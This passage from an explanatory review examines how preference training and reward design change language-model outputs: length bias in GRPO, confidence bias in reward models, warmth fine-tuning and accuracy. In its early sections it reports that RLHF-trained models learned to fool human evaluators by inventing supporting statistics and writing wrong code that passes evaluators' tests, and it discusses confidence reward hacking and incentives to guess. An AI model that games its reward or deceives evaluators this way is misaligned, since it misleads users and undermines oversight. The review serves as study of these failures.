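| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With 250 questions, a change of a few points in either direction could be chance, so the safest reading is that accuracy did not rise. However, RLHF harmed people's ability to check the work. After RLHF, readers accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, compared with the half they would have accepted by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes for both models, so they weren't making less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

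Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved on both tasks, and wrong outputs misled evaluators much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. The models therefore had room to become more accurate, but the imperfect rewards had directed their training toward other behavior.

Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with figures on economic returns, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The original model also tended to contradict itself, for instance by defending option A for several sentences and then choosing B. The trained model argued for one option throughout, and its logical errors were harder to spot.

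The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the original model's, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, though training never included them. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's program only 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the error in the original model's program because it was in a small, clearly named function, but accepted the trained model's program.

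Only some of these changes are stylistic. A program's layout is a matter of style, but an invented statistic is a false claim, and a program that handles easy inputs behaves differently from one that crashes on them. Wang and colleagues put fabricated reasoning in a different category of reward hacking from verbosity for much the same reason. The programming reward depended only on passing two tests, and the messier code was a side effect. Wen and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that training on human-like approval can raise approval without raising accuracy. But they didn't test more persuasive wording with the content held constant, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from style.

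### The length bias inside GRPO

In mathematics and coding, developers can often avoid human judgements by rewarding a model only when a program confirms its final answer. Even then, the training calculation can favour certain long answers. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such a bias in GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

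Leaving out the KL penalty and the limits on the size of each update, GRPO maximizes the average over a group of $G$ answers of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t})}.$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and the fraction inside the sum compares the new and old probabilities of each token, given the text before it. $A_i$ is the answer's score relative to its group, which is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Dividing by $|o_i|$ spreads one reward or penalty across all the tokens in an answer.

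If two wrong answers each have a penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. Training therefore pushes down each token of the long wrong answer a quarter as hard, and the model learns to avoid short mistakes faster than long ones. Correct answers are rewarded instead of penalized, so each token of a short correct answer is pushed up harder than each token of a long one. Over many updates, correct answers should get shorter and wrong ones longer.

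This is closely related to stylistic reward hacking but doesn't fit the definition, because a long wrong answer earns the same reward as a short one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such distortions come from how GRPO normalizes and combines rewards, and that a checkable reward alone does not produce them.

Liu and colleagues corrected the bias with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. They compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition-style mathematics problems and testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The bias had mainly wasted computation,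 since a long wrong answer scores no lower than a short wrong one.

Liu and colleagues also reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model trained by the corrected method. That was a record for a model of this kind at the time, but it is weak evidence of the correction's effect, because they also chose a particular base model, prompt format and set of training questions.

The correction also had little effect on accuracy in other experiments. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and the performance trends were the same with ordinary GRPO and the unbiased version. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests only the part of the correction that removes division by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks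 was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. Every answer in this test scored either 0 or 1, so there were no small score differences due to style for the division to magnify.

Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in reasoning length this bias explains. DeepSeek described R1-Zero's lengthening answers as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on and check its work. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cause is giving every token in an answer an equal share of the credit. In Liu and colleagues' runs, answers still lengthened somewhat under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the division by length can't be the whole explanation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that the correction also makes the training updates noisier, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes it and similar changes as only a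 partial remedy for length bias.

Five open-source implementations of PPO contained the same division, although PPO's own formula doesn't. One of them was TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, so some of the lengthening they attributed to reward models may have come from the training code. The code probably wasn't the main cause, because when they balanced the Stack data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the SFT model's 203.

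### Reward models that grade each step

Some developers train models on mathematics with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. This can catch a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, but it reintroduces a learned judge and any biases it has.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested these models for length bias by padding individual steps. They duplicated text or had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a step in more words, keeping its meaning and correctness the same. The longer versions consistently received higher scores. Because the content was fixed, this is clearer evidence of a bias towards style than a correlation between length and reward in ordinary answers.

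They then measured how much the bias reduces accuracy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a process reward model selected the solution whose weakest step had the highest score. Averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, 57.9% of the selected solutions were correct. With a version of the reward model corrected for length, 61.5% were correct, and the selected solutions were about 41% shorter. When two smaller models wrote the solutions, the gain was only 1.1 points.

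Some of the 3.6-point gain may come from the corrected model's further training on whether steps were right or wrong, rather than from removing the bias. Subtracting a penalty for length raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Still, the experiment shows how a preference for wordy steps could lower accuracy without making the solver less capable, because the scorer may rank a longer, incorrect solution above a correct one among the 16. Zheng and colleagues also used both versions as rewards in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The corrected reward gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than the original. This is evidence that the biased reward led to lower accuracy than a better reward would, but it doesn't show that the model became less accurate than it was before training.

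Longer reasoning steps don't always get higher scores. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, when judging reasoning steps, marked them correct less often than it should have, by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points for longer ones. Length may not be the cause, because long steps tend to come late in a solution and involve calculation, both of which also lowered the judge's ratings. But a model trained against this judge might learn to write steps that are too short. Developers would need to measure the direction of their own judge's bias before correcting for it.

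### Accuracy at different lengths

The most direct recent test of how length after training relates to accuracy is *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026). They trained three small models by reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and varied only how strongly the reward penalized length. Each setting produced a model with a different typical output length.

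In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best model trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained without one scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one and a half problems per attempt, and the 24.7% is the best result from several settings. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B, did as well or slightly better without a penalty. But the pattern appeared with three kinds of length penalty, so one badly chosen penalty is unlikely to have produced it.

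Nohara and colleagues found that the models writing the longest answers had not simply become worse at mathematics. They sampled many answers to each problem, and the share of problems where the most common answer was correct kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of individual answers was flat or falling.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model that writes short answers gets problem A right in 9 of 10 attempts and problem B right in 3, giving the same wrong answer to B the other 7 times. Its accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is right only on A. A model that writes longer answers gets A right 6 times and B right 5 times, and its errors are scattered over many different answers. Its accuracy is 55%, but its most common answer is right on both problems, so a user who took a majority vote over several attempts would do better with it.

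In some settings, then, accuracy was lower than after training with a moderate length penalty, though this doesn't mean it fell below the model's score before training. The experiment also differs from stylistic reward hacking. Nohara and colleagues never rewarded length, and most of the extra text is presumably intermediate steps, some of them useful, whereas a chatbot's extra text might be pleasantries or repetition.

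Direct evidence on code is thin. Nohara and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on HumanEval and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks, but they tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found that code correctness stayed flat, but their reward was unrelated to length. Yuan's preference pairs favoured long answers, and the model got worse at writing tool calls, but length wasn't the only difference within those pairs. A more direct test would reward a model for longer explanations and comments, and then run its code.

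## Experiments on hedging and expressed confidence

Preference training can change how confident a model sounds as well as how much it writes. A reward model that favours confident wording makes a model more likely to present guesses as facts. A grader that penalizes every false claim can instead make answers vaguer, since a vague answer contains fewer claims that could be false. Either change can happen without any loss of knowledge, but both affect how many wrong answers reach users and how easily users can spot them.

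### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, and it claims 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right. The second group is perfectly calibrated, but only 75% of the answers in the first group are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving each group $b$ a weight equal to its share of the answers:

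$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big| = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. For example, a second model that claimed 69% confidence on all 100 questions and got 69 right would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The second model has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing at random, and the first has one of about 0.58.

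### Reward models that prefer confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that reward models favour stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality. The researchers took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

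They also compared two public models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with the versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the earlier versions' confidence varied, while the later versions' confidence was mostly near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves, with and without a correction for this bias. One correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answers in its data and low confidence on the rejected ones. The other, PPO-C, removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer and then adjusts the reward:

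$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward without the confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, an answer one point above the average gains 0.8 points, and an answer one point below it loses 0.8.

The table shows Llama3-8B's results on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, when the model wrote out its working. The average confidence is inferred by adding the ECE to the accuracy, which is valid if the model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses.

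| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.8% | 0.437 | 98.5% | 0.51 |
| PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 99.6% | 0.52 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 74.3% | 0.255 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 96.1% | 0.55 |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 91.8% | 0.56 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error because the model got more questions right, but the model was almost completely certain both before and after PPO. Leng and colleagues describe PPO as harming calibration, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of their 12 comparisons between SFT and PPO for Llama3-8B. Their evidence that reward models prefer confidence is much stronger than their evidence that PPO makes calibration worse.

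Accuracy also rose by 19 percentage points despite the biased reward. The corrected versions scored 2 to 3 points higher than PPO on similar prompts, so the bias might have held accuracy back a little. But GSM8K has only about 1,300 test questions, and PPO-M's reward model had received extra training on which answers were better. With Mistral-7B, all three methods scored about 60%. Both corrections depend on preference labels or reward scores, so a polished wrong answer could still earn a bonus for confidence.

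Later studies find the same preference when answers express doubt in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that an unbiased reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All the reward models in its tests significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking out the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

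Language models acting as judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against phrases that signal how sure an answer is, especially those expressing uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the penalty on hedging to human raters, citing evidence that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. They also found that penalizing length raised confidence and lowered accuracy.

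The training method also seems to affect how well confidence is calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which SFT tended to produce calibrated confidence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO produced overconfidence. The paper also tested six leading models. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The test asked models to judge a writer's age, so the result may not carry over to ordinary factual questions.

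### Rewarding honest confidence

If the correct answer is known, developers can reward calibration directly. They often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $z$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is only $-(c-z)^2$, a model can get the best possible score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

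*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines such loopholes under the name "confidence reward hacking" and shows that the problem can arise with practical datasets. Adding a point for each correct answer closes the loophole. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2,$$

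which is highest when $c = p$ and equals $p^2$ there. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

Actual training may fall short of this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models rarely state low confidence before reinforcement learning, with fewer than 5% of responses stating confidence below 50%. Training can't reinforce confidence levels that the model almost never states. A calibration reward lowered the ECE by shifting the model's stated confidence among a few common values, but it didn't improve the AUC. The model's confidence moved closer to its average accuracy without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

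### Why guessing pays

Grading only for correctness can still encourage overconfidence. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. If it responds "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no false statements, whereas if it guesses, it averages a score of 64 and 36 false statements.

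Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best strategy, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use it, including tests of mathematics and code. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but a fair answer containing invented details may still score higher under its rubric. As an example of a model guessing instead of declining, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

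They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) With a 1-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would score 28 and the honest one would still score 60.

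The incentive is clear, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from it. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They also cite evidence that preference training reduces some factual errors, such as common misconceptions.

Guessing changes what an answer claims as well as how it sounds, so it isn't purely stylistic, but it complicates any measurement of the alignment tax. A model trained to admit ignorance could score lower on a benchmark without having lost any knowledge, while one trained to guess confidently could score higher and give users more false statements.

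### Rewards that penalize false claims

A grader that checks individual claims should discourage bluffing, but a model can also satisfy it by committing to less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write long image captions, includes a safeguard against this. Its judge compares a caption with a reference caption and checks each difference against the image. If the image clearly shows a red car, the judge should count "possibly red" as an error. The method then multiplies the reward by

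$$\exp\!\big(-0.1 \times \max(0,\; n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases and $n_{\mathrm{free}}$ allows about one per 90 words. One excess hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905 and five multiply it by 0.607.

The penalty clearly limited hedging, which fell from 1.75 to 0.89 hedges per 100 words, just below the rate of about 1.1 allowed without penalty. But *ClaimDiff-RL* reports no hedging rate from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that training had increased hedging. There is also little sign that the extra hedges were hiding errors. If they had been, removing them should have exposed more false claims, but these went from 1.60 per caption without the penalty to 1.52 with it. The phrase list includes words like "approximately" and "appears", so the penalty can also discourage honest expressions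 of uncertainty.

*ClaimDiff-RL* gives better evidence that models avoid errors by leaving things out. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced false claims, but captions became much shorter and omitted important facts more often. In the version without a reference caption, the average score on a separate captioning test fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

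Changing the subject is another way to avoid false claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long factual answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for supporting evidence on the web. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the full reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the original model's answer}].$$

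The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with a language model judging relevance. Chen and colleagues switched the terms on and off and averaged the results over six benchmarks. GPT-4o compared the responses with the original model's to determine the win rate.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
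| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the win rate fell below 50% because some of the facts in the answers had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward made this worse, even though precision and the number of supported claims went up. The relevance reward brought the win rate to 54.4% and kept a 23.1-point gain in precision.

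Chen and colleagues warn that a precision reward can make answers less detailed, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose. The $+1$ in the denominator may have helped, since an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 while one with ten scores 0.91. The experiment included no human evaluation, and the win rate reflects any biases GPT-4o has. Still, its drop under the precision reward is hard to attribute to hedging, because the answers contained more facts and the problem was their relevance.

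Vague answers can also score higher when nobody checks the facts. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague statements more strongly than people do. Together with the penalty on explicit doubt, this preference could teach a model to replace "I'm not sure" with a broad statement that is hard to prove wrong.

### Whether hedges reflect doubt

Hedging helps users if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Hedging out of habit adds length but no information. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses phrases such as "probably" with a consistent meaning, even if people use them differently.

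Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question again several times. If two of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the confidence is 0.8. Averaging these scores over all sentences that contain "probably" gives a model's average confidence when it uses that word on a given task. They did this for 13 models and 11 datasets, telling the models to hedge when uncertain.

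The averages predicted a model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same task, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16. Across tasks, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase could reflect quite different levels of confidence in different tasks.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, a hedge signals some doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little reliable information. These results concern consistency, not accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. All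 the models had gone through RLHF, so the study can't show whether preference training caused the problem.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compares hedging with correctness when models are not asked to hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% vs. 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. When a question left out necessary context and a model answered anyway, it stated its assumption or mentioned the gap only 5.7% of the time.

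Habitual hedging may be more common in essays. In *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), Bakhshi compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people and found that the models' essays had twice the density of "performed hesitancy", meaning language that sounds uncertain without identifying any real limit to the evidence. However, the models had instructions to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers didn't, which could explain some of the difference. The study didn't check whether the essays were accurate.

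The closest evidence on whether lower confidence reduces accuracy in mathematics is Leng and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where stated confidence fell with no loss of accuracy. But the model reported that confidence as a number alongside its answer. Doubt within the working could matter more, because reasoning models often express uncertainty when they backtrack or try another approach. Penalizing expressions of doubt might also discourage the checking that goes with them, while rewarding them might produce the expressions without the checking. None of these experiments tested either possibility, or measured how training a model to hedge affects the code it writes.

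## Experiments on warmth

In the *Nature* study from April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a chatbot friendlier makes it less accurate. Across five models, the warmer versions made more errors, even though a friendlier tone doesn't require changing the facts in an answer. Six months later, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the first study lacked and attributed most of the decline to fine-tuning itself. Both studies mainly used SFT, and only one small experiment used warmth as a reward.

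### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled equally from six categories, including factual questions, technical requests and refusals. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking, while keeping every fact, equation and block of code. They trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. For the four open models they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

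Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases like "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases like "The stranger said". This measure is crude. When Shi and colleagues compared it with human ratings, the more empathetic of two replies scored higher only 31% of the time, and the measure did worst when the other reply was short and neutral. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and the raters too found the retrained models warmer.

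The accuracy tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o marked the answers. It had instructions to pass an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, so friendly padding alone should not have made an answer fail. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time.

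Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the model and the task. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then cited declassified documents in support of the escape.

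The team then added personal remarks to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the remark was sad, such as one about work being overwhelming, and shrank to 5.2 points when it expressed admiration for the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and added an emotional remark.

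The fall in accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives each model's fall in percentage points, as reported in the preprint of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The last row is a simple average of the five models, so it differs slightly from the regression figures.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
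|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions. The finding that sadness increases the loss therefore rests on three of the five models.

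### Percentage points and percentages

The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", although the average is 7.43, because the larger numbers come from particular models in particular conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model in 18 conditions (nine kinds of context, each with and without a false belief). Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B account for nearly all of these. The top of the range is close to the 27.5 points that Qwen-32B lost with sad users who held a false belief. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points.

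Press coverage turned percentage points into percentages. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". Neuroscience News' *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* similarly says they are 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors. A loss of accuracy and an increase in mistakes are different quantities. On plain questions, the five models' average error rate rose 6.8 points, from 18.7% to 25.4%, which is 36% more mistakes but an 8% relative loss of accuracy. In Qwen-32B's worst condition, the error rate more than doubled, from 23.2% to 50.7%. The press figure of 10 to 30% more mistakes is therefore too low even for the average plain question.

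The paper also reports an average relative increase of 60.3%. This is the mean of the relative increases on each task, so the disinformation prompts, which the original models rarely got wrong, raise it.

The claim that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs appears in the paper, the press release and Ibrahim and colleagues' web summary. The figure roughly matches the relative rise in errors when users state such beliefs, but those errors include questions that the warm model would get wrong even if the user stated no belief. In the preprint's regression, warmth training adds 7.6 points of error when the user states no belief and 11.0 when the user states a false one, so only the 3.4-point difference is extra sycophancy. The rest is ordinary error, which is arguably more worrying because it occurs even when the user asks a neutral question.

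### Tests of other explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was the cause. On GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, no model's score changed by more than 2.7 points. MMLU scores were also nearly unchanged, except that Llama-8B fell by 8.6 points, from 63.8% to 55.2%. But Llama-8B lost almost nothing on the plain free-text questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points on those questions and nothing on MMLU. A general loss of knowledge would not produce that pattern. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

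Reply length explains little of the effect. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' replies 877, and longer replies were slightly more accurate. After an adjustment for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

Refusals may matter a little more, at least for medicine, because the scoring excluded them. According to the preprint, the original Llama models declined about 5% of MedQA prompts, and the warm versions declined fewer than 1%. If the originals had been declining the hardest questions, their accuracy would look better than it was. This could account for at most 4 or 5 points of those two models' losses on MedQA, and probably much less.

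The most informative check was "cold" training. The team rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. They also tried giving the original models a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for warmth. For the two open models, the preprint lists these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

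| Model and question | Warm training | Cold training | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen-32B, sad user with false belief | −27.5 | −0.2 | −10.3 |
| Llama-70B, plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama-70B, sad user with false belief | −10.2 | +4.2 | −3.7 |

Warm and cold training used the same conversations and settings for these two models, so the large gap between the warm and cold versions must come from how GPT-4o rewrote the replies. The comparison is weaker when GPT-4o is also the trained model, because the team used a lower learning rate for its cold version after finding that cold training was unstable.

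Cold training is not quite a neutral control. Llama-70B gained 7 points from it, and the model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts from 1,617 rewritten chats. More likely, the direct style made it commit to answers it already knew. If directness can raise accuracy, cold training may have hidden some damage from the fine-tuning, and part of the gap between the warm and cold models is a benefit of coldness. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone.

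The warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy in both rows of the table but raised Llama-70B's on plain questions. Warmth can evidently reduce accuracy without additional training, but not in every model.

### A control without any change of tone

Shi and colleagues supplied the missing baseline. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with more conversations (15,870) and made three versions. The "no-tone" version kept the original ChatGPT replies. For the warm version, they rewrote the replies using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The "adaptive" version used a tone suited to the request. It was direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when correcting a user's mistake, professional for medicine, law and safety, and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and ran 11 tests on them.

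The table gives the change from the original model, in percentage points, on the seven tests that have right answers. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and Medical-o1 tests medical reasoning. "DeepSeek" is a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek adapted for step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, no-tone | Llama-3.1-8B, warm | Qwen3-8B, no-tone | Qwen3-8B, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
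|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| HumanEval | +1 | +4 | −13 | −13 | −2 | +3 |
| LogiQA | 0 | −3 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −1 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Medical-o1 | −1 | −2 | −12 | −14 | −10 | −10 |

Averaged over the 21 results, the no-tone models lost 7.0 points, the warm models 5.6 and the adaptive models 5.2. Warm training did worse than no-tone training in eight of the 21 comparisons, but never by more than 4 points. On HumanEval, the only coding test in either study, the warm model matched or beat the no-tone model every time. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cause is distribution shift, meaning that training on ShareGPT's long, meandering conversations makes a model worse at answering the tests' single, precise questions, whatever the tone.

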